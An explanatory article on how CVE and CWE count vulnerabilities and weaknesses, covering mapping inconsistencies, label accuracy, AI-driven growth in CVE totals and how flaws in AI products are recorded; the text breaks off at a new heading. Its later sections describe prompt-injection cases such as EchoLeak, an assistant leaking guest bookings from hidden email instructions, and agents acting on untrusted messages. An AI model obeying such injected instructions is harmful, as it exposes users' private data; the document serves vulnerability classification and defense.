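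A CVE Record may carry several CWE numbers because the vulnerability combines several weaknesses or because organizations disagree about how to classify it. The CNA that published the record can supply a number, and CISA and the NVD's analysts can each add another. NIST's *CWE Statistics for Black Lantern Security as of 02/18/2026* (2026) lists CVE-2026-2103, for which the CNA chose CWE-321 (a hard-coded cryptographic key) and NIST chose its parent, CWE-798 (hard-coded credentials in general). The difference may arise because the NVD normally uses the short list in View-1003.

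In the data that Kelm and colleagues used, 77% of records had no CWE number, 22% had one, and fewer than 1% had several. CNAs have since supplied these numbers more often. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), which accompanies its yearly ranking of weaknesses, reports that CNAs did so for 67% of the records in that year's dataset, up from 53% a year earlier.

### Six vulnerabilities at four levels

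Suppose the hotel software company from the previous section has six vulnerabilities, each with its own CVE ID. Its analysts map each one to the most specific accurate CWE entry. A manager wants to know how many kinds of mistake the programmers are making.

| Vulnerability | Entry recorded | Base | Class | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in Booking | CWE-89 | CWE-89 | CWE-74 | CWE-707 |
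| SQL injection in Restaurant | CWE-89 | CWE-89 | CWE-74 | CWE-707 |
| Cross-site scripting in Spa | CWE-79 | CWE-79 | CWE-74 | CWE-707 |
| Eval injection in Booking | CWE-95 | CWE-94 | CWE-74 | CWE-707 |
| Path traversal with `../` in Spa | CWE-24 | CWE-22 | CWE-706 | CWE-664 |
| Path traversal with `....//` in Restaurant | CWE-34 | CWE-22 | CWE-706 | CWE-664 |
| **Distinct entries** | **5** | **4** | **2** | **2** |

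The answer is five, four or two. Even these figures depend on which line of descent is followed and which base and class are used, because some entries have more than one parent and some lines contain more than one base or class. The table follows one line for each vulnerability and uses the most general base and class on it. Following every line would produce more classes.

Suppose an analyst maps the eval injection to both CWE-95 and its parent, CWE-94. The six vulnerabilities then have seven mappings and six distinct entries, although nobody has found another mistake. If the manager's software also adds each child's total to its parent's, it counts the eval injection twice under CWE-94. To prevent this, the software has to count each CVE ID only once per CWE entry.

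While preparing its 2025 CWE Top 25, MITRE flagged 9,468 CVE Records whose mappings seemed too general or otherwise doubtful. The CNA with the most flagged records, 1,884, often listed both the correct specific entry and its parent. The extra mappings influenced the dataset "considerably", according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), so the CWE team removed that CNA's parent entries wherever it had also listed a child.

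Rolling children up into parents can be sensible, but it changes the totals a lot. Until 2025, MITRE converted each mapping to its nearest ancestor among the 130 or so weaknesses in View-1003 and excluded mappings that had none. It then switched to counting mappings as recorded. Under the new method, Improper Privilege Management (CWE-269) had 219 vulnerabilities in the 2025 data, but it would have had 633 with all its children included. Someone who compared the 219 with the previous year's figure might have mistaken the change in method for a large improvement in how programmers manage privileges.

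### How often people choose the right entry

In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) checked the NVD's labels for 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software. They built a tool, CWEAgent, that picks a CWE entry after examining the advisory, the faulty code and the fix. A separate part of the tool judges whether the NVD's label is defensible. They didn't train CWEAgent on NVD labels because it could have learned the mistakes they were looking for.

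The NVD's label matched CWEAgent's choice exactly for 49.70% of the vulnerabilities. For another 31.37%, the label was different but defensible, usually because CWE entries overlap, and for 3.63% it contradicted the evidence. The 49.70% figure probably understates the labels' accuracy. CWEAgent picked the correct entry for only 85 of 100 vulnerabilities in a test set with carefully chosen labels, so it would also disagree with some good NVD labels.

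The figure for clear errors is more reliable because people checked it. They confirmed that 434 of the 564 labels the tool flagged as contradicting the evidence were wrong, or just under 3% of the whole sample. One of these labels was for a flaw in software that encrypts messages using random numbers that must never repeat under the same key. If one repeats, an attacker can recover a secret and forge messages. The NVD filed the flaw under its consequence, exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200). The mistake was reusing the number, which has its own CWE entry (CWE-323), so a count of CWE-323 cases would miss this flaw.

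The 434 errors involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right entries, so a few correction rules wouldn't solve the problem. Counting at a more general level wouldn't solve it either, because about 80% of the errors put the vulnerability in the wrong family.

For anyone counting weaknesses, the defensible disagreements seem more troublesome than the errors. They were almost nine times as common, and more care would not remove them all, because two competent analysts can choose different entries and both have good reasons. Nong and colleagues also found that label quality varied more between CNAs than between years, programming languages or severity levels. If a CNA with unusual labeling habits starts publishing more records, some weaknesses may seem to become more common for that reason alone.

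Mapping shows signs of improvement. Among mappings to the 25 entries in MITRE's ranking, the share that used discouraged entries fell from 10.19% in 2024 to 5.42% in 2025. Part of the drop comes from the switch to counting entries as recorded, but MITRE also found a drop under the old method. In Nong and colleagues' broader sample, which goes back to 2017, more than 16% of assignments used discouraged or prohibited entries.

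MITRE also asked the CNAs themselves to check the 9,468 doubtful records. They responded on 2,459 of them, either confirming or correcting the mapping.

### How often language models choose the right entry

At a CVE forum on July 30, 2026, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on how well language models can label records with CWE entries. The models were better at recognizing that code was vulnerable than at naming the CWE entry, and they sometimes found the right general family but the wrong entry within it. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), models may help narrow down the candidates, but people should not treat the models as authoritative. The notes include no scores.

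Okeke used data from *SecVulEval* (2025), a collection of 25,440 C and C++ functions covering 5,867 CVE IDs. Its CWE labels come from the NVD, and Okeke acknowledged that some may be wrong. A model that chose a better CWE entry than the NVD's analyst would be marked wrong.

Models are better at choosing a CWE entry when they can read the CVE description, which often names the mistake or comes close. For models working from code, *VulReaD* (2026) reports a best macro-F1 score of 34.4% on one dataset. Macro-F1 measures how well a model avoids both missed cases and false alarms, and gives every CWE type equal weight. For models working from descriptions, *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026) reports that GPT-4 chose the right entry 72.0% of the time in an earlier test, and that a much smaller model trained for the task reached 87.4%. The smaller model's test contained only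 records on which different labels agreed, so it may have been easier.

A model's accuracy at finding the right family can also overstate its ability. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested whether models could place vulnerable code under the correct top-level entry in View-1000. On one dataset, the best model was right 61.0% of the time, but the best score was 23.8% when every family had equal weight, regardless of how common it was. The models apparently got the higher scores by favoring the common families. These were small or older models, and newer ones may well do better.

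Kelm and colleagues trained three text classifiers on CVE descriptions, and all three confused much the same entries. For example, they labeled 28–30% of command injections (CWE-77) as operating-system command injections (CWE-78), a child of CWE-77. On the 25 most common CWE types, the best macro-F1 scores were about 81%, and about 90% when any entry from the right family counted as correct. Kelm and colleagues attribute the shared errors mainly to the structure of CWE. That is plausible, but all three classifiers learned from the same human labels, so they may have picked up the same inconsistencies in those labels.

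Researchers don't agree on how to score such near misses. One of the scoring rules in *From SFT to RL* (2026) accepts a direct parent or child of the right entry. The CWE CVE Benchmark, a community project to build a shared test, plans to give partial credit for related entries. Giving credit for near misses is reasonable if the aim is to send a report to the right specialist. It is less suitable for counting weaknesses, because each time a model chooses CWE-78 instead of CWE-77, the count for CWE-78 goes up and the count for CWE-77 goes down.

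## What totals of vulnerabilities and weaknesses measure

Suppose the hotel software company recorded 30 new vulnerabilities in Booking last year and five this year. A manager might conclude that few flaws remain. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The unit stayed fixed, so one entry covers as much as it did before.
2. Search effort stayed fixed, so people looked equally hard with equally good tools.
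3. The company recorded what people found, or at least the same share of it.

If one of these premises is false, the drop may have another cause. The company may have started merging similar bugs, lost its best tester, or stopped publishing minor flaws. People who argue that software with many new entries must be insecure rely on the same premises.

Steve Christey at MITRE and Brian Martin at the Open Security Foundation maintained vulnerability databases and were tired of seeing others misuse their data. *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), their paper for the Black Hat security conference, describes four biases in vulnerability statistics. Abstraction bias arises because databases differ in how many flaws they put under one identifier, so the unit being counted varies. Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine and which sources a database monitors. Publication bias comes from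 what researchers and databases decide to publish. Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and scoring a flaw, such as exaggerating its severity or reporting a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

### How much one entry covers

The same ten vulnerabilities may get one identifier in one database and ten in another. Christey and Martin considered such differences in abstraction the most common source of trouble for people analyzing the data. In 2016, CVE also switched from separating vulnerabilities by type and version to separating them by whether they can be fixed independently, so its totals from before and after the change measure slightly different things.

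The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows how much a recording policy can matter. Its developers became a CNA in February 2024. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the team assigns an ID to "any bugfix that they identify". It does so because the kernel lies beneath all the other software on a machine, so almost any bug in it might help an attacker, and the developers often can't tell whether a bug does when they fix it.

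Jones (2024), a member of the team, warns against taking that phrase literally in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*. A repair to a broken LED driver would not get an ID, but a repair to a crash or a buffer overflow might. At first, all three members reviewed every change to the stable kernel and voted on it. A change got an ID if all three voted for it, and another review if two did. The team reviewed 16,514 changes this way and assigned 863 IDs, a rate of about 5%. It withdrew 65 assignments after objections.

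The Linux kernel team published 4,325 CVEs in 2024, according to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* (2026). LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* quotes a post in which Greg Kroah-Hartman, a member of the team, ranked it third among CVE issuers that year and first in 2025. The jump in 2024 came after a change in who decided what to record, and the new people recorded more, so it doesn't mean that Linux became more dangerous.

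The kernel team also ties each ID to the change that fixed the problem. In 2013, about 20 information leaks in the kernel shared one CVE ID. If developers fixed 20 such leaks in separate changes today, the team would probably assign about 20 IDs. It normally assigns an ID only after a fix has reached a stable version, so a rise in the kernel's total partly measures how much its developers have fixed.

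Comparing products by their CVE counts is risky. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026) reports counts that Kroah-Hartman posted for the first half of 2026. Linux came first with 2,308 CVEs, ahead of Google with 1,752, Microsoft with 843 and Apple with 284. His explanation was that companies such as Microsoft and Apple request IDs only for flaws they rate "high", while open-source projects often have to report everything because they can't know how people will use their code.

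A Linux maintainer has an obvious interest in that explanation. Whether or not it is right, the ranking also compares Linux with Google and Microsoft, which each make many products. Kroah-Hartman therefore posted a second list by product, in which Linux had 2,309 CVEs and "Windows 10 Version 1607" had 284. That list counts a single version of Windows as a product but groups all of Linux together.

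### How hard people look

One person can change a total. Christey and Martin recall a researcher who, in August 2008, used a simple but effective method to look for symlink-following flaws (CWE-61). The search produced a spike that stood out in ten years of data, although programmers had not started making that mistake more often. Another researcher had published many flaws in industrial control systems but then began keeping them private for business reasons. A decision like that lowers the total without removing any flaws.

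AI tools have now changed search effort across the whole industry. Two officials at CISA wrote that AI was "vastly increasing the pace" of discovery, as CyberScoop (2026) reported. In July 2026, Microsoft's monthly update fixed 570 vulnerabilities, almost three times as many as in June, and the company attributed the jump to AI. (Some outside tallies passed 620 because they included flaws in other makers' components.)

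Forecasters underestimated the growth in CVEs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 CVEs for 2025, and 18,247 for 2026 by mid-April, 27.9% more than in the same period a year earlier. It also reports forecasts from the analyst Jerry Gamblin and from FIRST, an association of security response teams. FIRST had to revise its forecast in June, as noze notes, and O'Flaherty cited a much higher one in September.

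| When published | Forecaster | CVEs expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February | FIRST | 50,000 |
| April | Jerry Gamblin | 70,135 |
| June | FIRST | about 66,000 |
| September | Cited by O'Flaherty | 96,000 |

The actual total had passed 100,000 by November 18, more than double the figure for all of 2025. It is very unlikely that software became twice as faulty in a year. Some of the growth may come from new, badly written programs, but the total doesn't show how much comes from those and how much from better searching in old ones.

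Linux counts are somewhat easier to compare, because the kernel team's published policy has changed little since 2024. Developers fixed about 500 CVEs per version on average during the 6.x series, according to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026). The figure passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and was close to 2,000 by September 2026. The 6.x series began before the kernel had its own CNA, so the change of policy may explain part of the rise. More searching probably explains most of the rest. Kroah-Hartman said in July that the number of flaws language models found was still increasing.

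The number of reports is no better as a measure of effort. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable. It was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Many were duplicates, because different researchers had found the same bugs with the same AI tools. The quality of reports also changed during the year. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, described the first four months of 2026 as full of inaccurate AI-generated reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). After that, the models produced mostly valid ones.

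### What reaches the list

Several people have to handle a finding before it becomes a CVE Record. At the CVE Program's July 30 forum, some participants described receiving ten times as many reports as before, along with false positives and large backlogs. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security pointed out that every finding still needs human review and coordination. When reviewers fall behind, the number of new records depends on how fast they work as well as on how many flaws people find.

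The kernel team published 432 CVEs on July 19 and 20. Kroah-Hartman explained that the team had cleared a queue that built up during six weeks of conferences and vacations. A chart of CVEs by day would show several quiet weeks and then a two-day spike that looked like a sudden crisis, even if the flaws had arrived at a steady rate.

Vulnerabilities in unreleased code normally get no CVE IDs, and Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom told the forum that AI tools were finding these too. If the maker of Booking finds and repairs 50 flaws in a new version before selling it, those flaws add nothing to the CVE total, while a competitor that skips the search and repairs the same 50 flaws after release may get 50 CVEs.

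CISA has warned federal agencies not to rely on CVE for a full inventory of vulnerabilities. In June 2026 it issued a directive telling them to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer less urgent ones (CISA, 2026). On August 25 it added questions and answers to its guidance. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, quotes one answer: "The CVE program is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities." CISA's examples of what CVE leaves out are flaws that come from the unique setup of one web service and exploitable settings in the systems that manage logins and identities. CISA says agencies should still fix both, but it considers the exclusions a useful part of the numbering rules because they keep the system usable.

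The number of organizations that can assign CVE IDs, known as CNAs, rose from 408 in September 2024 to 502 at the end of March 2026 and to more than 530 by August. By August, GitHub alone had published over 7,000 IDs in 2026, which Ficorilli believed was a record for any CNA in one year. Gamblin told the July forum that having more CNAs brings in flaws that might previously have gone undocumented. If so, the total has risen partly because recording has improved.

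OpenAI and Anthropic have recently joined as temporary CNAs. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for an initial six months. The companies must provide reproducible evidence for each vulnerability, have a human validate it, and supply a complete CWE mapping. They may not assign an ID if the product's supplier is a CNA. If the supplier isn't one, they must contact it and let it choose a CNA. If nobody else has assigned an ID after 72 hours, they can do so themselves.

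The pilot will probably affect the totals by getting vulnerabilities in products without their own CNA onto the list faster. It also deliberately introduces selection bias, because the CVE Program recommends that the companies concentrate on critical and widely used software, unresponsive suppliers, and products that no supplier CNA covers. This focus is sensible, but a rise in CVEs for those products would partly reflect the recommendation.

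Under the pilot's rules, an AI company must not assign an ID if attackers could reach the flaw only in an unsupported installation, or in one with no meaningful relevance to real-world security. The kernel team usually doesn't try to make that judgment, because it doesn't know how people use the kernel. So the same bug could get an ID from one CNA and not from another.

### Counting kinds of weakness

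People who want to know which mistakes matter most often turn to MITRE's yearly CWE Top 25. MITRE takes the CVE Records from a fixed period and gives each weakness a score based on how common it is and how severe its vulnerabilities are:

`frequency = (n − lowest n) / (highest n − lowest n)`

`severity = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)`

`score = 100 × frequency × severity`

Here *n* is the number of vulnerabilities mapped to the weakness, and *s* is their average severity on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). MITRE compares *n* with the lowest and highest numbers for any weakness, and *s* with the lowest and highest CVSS scores in the data.

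Because frequency is relative, a weakness's score can fall without the weakness becoming rarer. Suppose cross-site scripting is the most common weakness, with 1,000 vulnerabilities, code injection has 400, and the rarest weakness has one. The frequency of code injection is 399/999, or about 0.4. If its severity is 0.8, its score is about 32. The next year, researchers find 2,000 cases of cross-site scripting and the same 400 of code injection. Code injection's frequency falls to 399/1,999 and its score to about 16. If every count had doubled instead, the scores would have stayed almost the same. The ranking can help a company decide what to work on first, but a lower score doesn't show that programmers are making that mistake less often.

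On the severity half, Christey and Martin noted that analysts often assume the worst possible impact when a report is vague. A weakness that researchers tend to describe poorly may therefore score higher than it deserves.

The data behind such rankings also changed in 2026. On April 15, NIST announced that the NVD would no longer analyze every CVE Record. It now prioritizes vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited and those in software that the federal government uses or that a US executive order defines as critical. Other records stay in the database without analysis, although anyone can email the NVD to request it. According to noze, the NVD also moved about 29,000 older records from its backlog to "Not Scheduled" status.

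The number of CVE Records doesn't change when the NVD stops analyzing some of them, but the number with a CWE label may. For low-priority records, the label now usually has to come from the CNA or CISA. Suppose the NVD used to label 300 SQL injections in small web programs. If CNAs label two-thirds of them, about the share they labeled in MITRE's 2025 dataset, and nobody labels the rest, the count for SQL injection in those programs would fall from 300 to 200 even though the number of flaws stayed the same. A count of 300 SQL injections in software the government uses would stay at 300.

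The CWE mappings required by the AI pilot should help a little, but they don't replace the NVD's separate assessment, and they cover only what two companies report.

### Forty findings over eight weeks

Now suppose all three premises hold. The hotel company's testers spend the same number of hours on Booking each week, use the same tools, and record every vulnerability under the same rules. They also map each one to a base-level CWE entry. After eight weeks they have found 40 vulnerabilities of eight kinds.

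| Week | New vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities so far | New kinds of weakness | Kinds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 31 | 0 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 35 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 8 |

On a chart, the total number of vulnerabilities would rise in nearly a straight line, while the number of kinds would rise quickly and then level off. The testers found 15 more vulnerabilities in the last three weeks, about as many as in the first three. A manager who saw only the number of kinds might miss this and think the testers had almost finished.

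The flat curve does support the narrower conclusion that the next vulnerability will probably be of a kind the testers already know. Statisticians can estimate the chance that it will be of a new kind with the Good–Turing method, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of findings. If two of the eight kinds have turned up only once in 40 findings, that chance is about 2/40, or 5%. The estimate is useful to a company deciding what to teach its programmers, but it doesn't show how many more vulnerabilities there are.

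The curve for kinds would have flattened eventually anyway, because CWE has fewer than a thousand weaknesses and people use only some of them. It might have flattened in the second week if the testers had used pillars, CWE's most general entries.

The straight line shows that the testers have not begun to run out of vulnerabilities, but not how many remain. If the line started to flatten while the testers worked just as hard, the company could reasonably infer that they were running out of flaws they could find. A better tool might still make the line climb again, as AI tools seem to have done for Linux.

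To estimate how many vulnerabilities remain, the company could hire a second team to search the same version independently. Suppose the second team finds 30, of which the first team had already found 20. This suggests that the first team found about two-thirds of all the vulnerabilities, so if it found 40, the total is about 60. Together the two teams have found 50 different vulnerabilities, so about ten remain. If the first team had already found only three of the 30, the estimated total would be 400, with more than 300 still to find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

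The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all the flaws are about equally easy to find. Two teams running the same AI tool would probably find many of the same bugs, which would make the estimate too low. A CVE total doesn't show the overlap between teams, because CVE aims to list each vulnerability once, however many people find it.

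## How CVE and CWE record flaws in AI products

CVE and CWE treat AI products much like other software, although CWE has a few entries for mistakes that occur only in products that use AI. This works well when the mistake is in the code around a model, but a flaw is harder to record when the model itself can't distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's.

Suppose the hotel software company adds an AI assistant to Booking. The assistant reads guests' emails and can look up or change reservations. Somebody sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant replies with another guest's travel dates. The company is a CNA, so it has to decide whether to assign a CVE ID.

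### When a flaw in an AI product gets a CVE ID

Under the CVE Program's Rule 4.2.3, the company, as a CNA, can't refuse or assign an ID solely because the assistant uses AI. It has to ask whether the flaw is in a product, whether an attacker can exploit it, and whether exploiting it violates a security policy. These questions are fairly easy to answer here, because guests should not see each other's bookings and the company could stop the assistant from opening any booking except the sender's.

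Other cases were less clear to the people who assign IDs. In early 2025 the CVE AI Working Group was drafting a document on the program's position, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for January 8. The group had run a survey that produced "surprisingly mixed results", as the CVE Program (2025) noted two weeks later. It was still working out basic terms, such as how a "model" differs from a "system". The Board wanted to explain its reasoning publicly before issuing formal guidance, so that the guidance would not surprise anyone. On February 18 the program published the blog post "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities", and the CVE Program (2025) then collected feedback on it from CNAs and other AI groups.

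By October the working group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release AI products, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October 1. The draft focused on prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, in which a program loads a saved model file and runs code an attacker has hidden in it. The group told the Board that most issues arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The Board discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. As of early December 2026, the program doesn't appear to have published it in either form.

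NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also releases models, takes a firmer position, arguing that CVE IDs belong to frameworks, applications and the interfaces that programs use to reach a model, and that talk of "model vulnerabilities" dilutes the purpose of CVE. For example, a thief may be able to copy a model by sending it a huge number of questions, but NVIDIA would look for the flaw in an application that offers the model without access controls or monitoring. The one gray area it recognizes is deliberate poisoning of a model's training data, which can create a reproducible flaw that exists only in that model.

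NVIDIA has an interest in CVE IDs not being assigned to models, but assigning them to applications instead suits CVE's unit, because an application has versions and its developer can change it. Although the hotel company can't make the model immune to hidden instructions, it can limit which bookings the assistant opens.

CNAs also differ on whether to assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that run only on the maker's servers, as many AI products do. OpenAI generally reserves no ID for server-side issues and assigns none for misconfigurations, according to its *CVE assignment policy*. In November 2026 Amazon assigned CVE-2026-136267 to a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted programming tool, even though Amazon had already fixed it and customers had nothing to do. The same kind of flaw could therefore add to the CVE total if it occurs at Amazon but not at OpenAI.

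### Four weaknesses specific to AI

As of version 4.20, CWE had four entries for mistakes that occur only in AI products. MITRE groups them under *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*.

| Entry | Level | Added | What the product does wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Class | 2018 | It recognizes images, sounds or other complex input automatically, but doesn't catch input that someone has altered to fool it |
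| CWE-1426 | Base | 2024 | It uses the output of generative AI without properly checking it against a security, content or privacy policy |
| CWE-1427 | Base | November 2024 | It builds prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that text from the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | Base | September 2025 | It runs a generative model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

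The hotel company could make all four mistakes. Its check-in camera might accept a doctored photo as another guest's face (CWE-1039). The assistant might write a reply containing a script, which Booking displays on a web page without checking it (CWE-1426). The company might paste guests' emails into the same prompt as its own instructions (CWE-1427). It might set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, so high that the assistant often confirms rooms that don't exist (CWE-1434).

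CWE-1434 would be difficult to count consistently because it applies when the error rate is "unacceptably high", and two analysts could easily disagree about which rates qualify.

CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, is the entry for what most people call prompt injection. It includes two examples with very different fixes. In the first, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, pasting the numbers the user supplies into a prompt. An attacker can type an extra instruction after the second number and get a pirate poem. The developer can prevent this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. Like the repair to the booking form, this small change stops every version of the attack.

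The second example is an assistant that tells jokes and has a secret token in its prompt. It may reveal the token to a user who asks about it. MITRE suggests instructing the model to refuse such requests, but warns that confirming the behavior is gone requires thorough testing and continuous monitoring. A better fix is to keep the token out of the prompt, so that the assistant can't reveal it. The assistant could still say other things it shouldn't.

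Booking's assistant is closer to the second example. Guests can write anything in an email, so no simple pattern separates harmless emails from malicious ones. The company would have to restrict what the assistant can access or do.

CWE-1427 doesn't cover everything people call prompt injection. MITRE lists that phrase as an alternate name but notes that it describes an attack, which may succeed because of this weakness or others. According to the mapping notes, a different entry might fit if the main problem is jailbreaking or that the product took in third-party text it should never have trusted.

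### Ordinary weaknesses in AI products

AI products also have plenty of ordinary flaws. The CWE view *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (CWE-1448), which MITRE added in April 2026, contains 17 weaknesses. Thirteen are common in all kinds of software, including path traversal, cross-site scripting and missing authorization, and the other four are specific to AI.

The view has two categories, one with four weaknesses and one with 16. Together they contain 17 distinct weaknesses, because three of the AI-specific entries also appear in CWE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*. Some of the 17 are subtypes of others in the view. Eval injection is a type of code injection, and CWE-1427 is a child of command injection (CWE-77).

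MITRE acknowledges in a note to the view that people still struggle to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. It explains that much of the recent research has dealt with attacks or with how AI systems are built, while research into weaknesses is at an early stage. MITRE adds that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve ordinary software mistakes.

Robust Intelligence (2024), an AI security company, attributed the difficulty to AI systems mixing instructions with data. MITRE considers this mixing less important. CWE defines most weaknesses by what a product does insecurely, whether the cause is its design, code, configuration or the data that shaped its model.

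MITRE is right that CWE can describe the behavior, but naming the mistake is harder. In the booking form, the programmer left out a step that keeps the surname separate from the command. A developer who builds a prompt carefully may have left out nothing, and the model may still follow the stranger's text. CWE-1427 rates cleaning up user input as a highly effective measure, but its longer description says that a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

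Version 5.0 of CWE should make it easier to record where such a weakness comes from. MITRE explains in CWE's *News & Events* (2026) that editors can now use AI-specific stages of development. CWE-1427 already lists one of these, training, as a stage at which a developer might introduce the weakness.

### Prompt injections counted as single vulnerabilities

When a CNA does assign an ID for a prompt injection, it normally counts each route by which outside text reaches something valuable as one flaw, however many wordings an attacker could use. One early case was CVE-2024-3303 in GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code. It allowed an attacker to extract the contents of a private issue, a note about a bug or task that only certain people should be able to read. The flaw has one ID, although GitLab had to fix it in three lines of releases, with versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, as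 its record in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* shows.

EchoLeak, another well-known flaw, also has one ID, CVE-2025-32711. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An attacker could make Copilot leak internal data by sending the user an email, and the user didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

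One product can have several such vulnerabilities. In July 2026, GitLab published CVE-2026-15077 for a flaw that could let its AI code review reveal information from projects a user had no right to see. In October, it published CVE-2026-96893 for a flaw that could let its AI agent features carry out commands and attribute them to other users. All three GitLab flaws have the same CWE number but affected different versions and had different fixes.

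The assistant OpenHuman received two CVE IDs on the same day, according to vuln.today, a site that tracks new vulnerabilities. In one flaw, background agents acted on instructions in incoming emails and chat messages without asking the user for approval. In the other, OpenHuman copied tool descriptions from outside servers straight into the model's prompt. The developers fixed both in version 0.57.13. They could have added the approval step without checking the tool descriptions, or vice versa, so the flaws are independently fixable and two IDs are correct. If the CNA had considered only the model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources, it would have counted one flaw, and OpenHuman's developers could not have fixed it.

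Outsiders can't always check whether flaws were counted correctly. On November 4, 2025, Salesforce published four CVE IDs for two programming tools, Agentforce Vibes Extension and Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder. Each tool had one flaw that allowed code injection and another that let an attacker change configuration files. Four is the right number if Salesforce wrote the faulty code separately for each tool. If the tools share that code, there should have been two IDs, but the published descriptions don't show whether they do.

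The Kiro Web flaw let an attacker run commands in a customer's hosted workspace, but only if the customer's agent used certain models. Amazon named five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. It assigned one ID and listed only Kiro Web as the affected product. Counting each combination of application and model separately would have produced at least five IDs. Amazon's choice makes sense because it could repair Kiro Web for all of those models at once.

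### Records under CWE-1427

In early December 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response center, listed 32 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, a tiny fraction of the CVE list. An earlier list from GCVE, with entries up to August 3, had 19. The total also depends on the database, since vuln.today's list had only 17 even though it ran to November 6.

Some of these flaws have nothing to do with AI, including two whose descriptions don't mention a language model. On December 3, IBM published CVE-2026-124158, a flaw in its operating system IBM i. A program calls a library (a file of shared code) without specifying exactly which one, so an attacker can make it run other code with administrator privileges. An installer from Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, has a similar flaw, CVE-2026-106020. It can load an attacker's file because it finds that file before the real one.

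Both are almost certainly mistakes for CWE-427, Uncontrolled Search Path Element, which describes this type of flaw. Someone seems to have typed an extra 1 or picked the wrong line from a menu. CISA added its own assessment to the IBM record within a day but did not change the CWE number. Two mistakes would hardly matter among thousands of SQL injections, but they could make up about 6% of a list of 32.

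Several of the remaining records are debatable. The mapping notes suggest that another entry might fit when a product trusts third-party text, yet CNAs have used CWE-1427 for attacks through emails, web pages and project files. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, used it for CVE-2026-4399, in which users could get a company's chatbot, Millie, to answer questions outside its permitted topics. That is close to a jailbreak. (The record gives 3.6.0 as the affected version and also as the version that fixed the problem.)

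A search for CWE-1427 can also miss prompt injections, because a CNA may label one by its result, such as code injection. CNAs sometimes list both the prompt injection and its result. The Kiro Web flaw is listed under CWE-1427 and operating-system command injection (CWE-78), so counting records by weakness would count it twice.

### AI-related records from 2021 to 2025

A broader approach is to search the whole CVE list for AI-related flaws. Maugeri (2025) did this for about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop. Maugeri built a system of AI agents in which one part proposes a classification and another criticizes it. The system sorted the records into three groups: records unrelated to AI, traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and "adversarial" flaws that involve attacks on the AI itself. It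 then matched the adversarial flaws to a NIST list of attack types.

About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Around 1,340 of these were traditional flaws (about 1.05% of all records) and around 670 were adversarial flaws (about 0.52%). This supports MITRE's point that many reported AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software mistakes. Adversarial flaws began to appear more often in 2024, but some of NIST's attack types remained rare.

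These percentages are so small that classification errors could change them substantially. If the system wrongly labeled 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole adversarial group. The split between the two AI groups may also depend on how detailed each CVE description is. Maugeri recommends also reading the full security advisories because the descriptions often lack detail.

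Even if half of the adversarial cases were errors, more than 300 would remain, about ten times as many as CIRCL listed under CWE-1427 a year later. Part of the gap exists because CWE-1427 wasn't available for most of the period and because prompt injection is only one kind of attack on AI. Still, anyone who used CWE-1427 alone to measure attacks on AI products would miss most of them.

### 1,359 vulnerabilities without CVE Records

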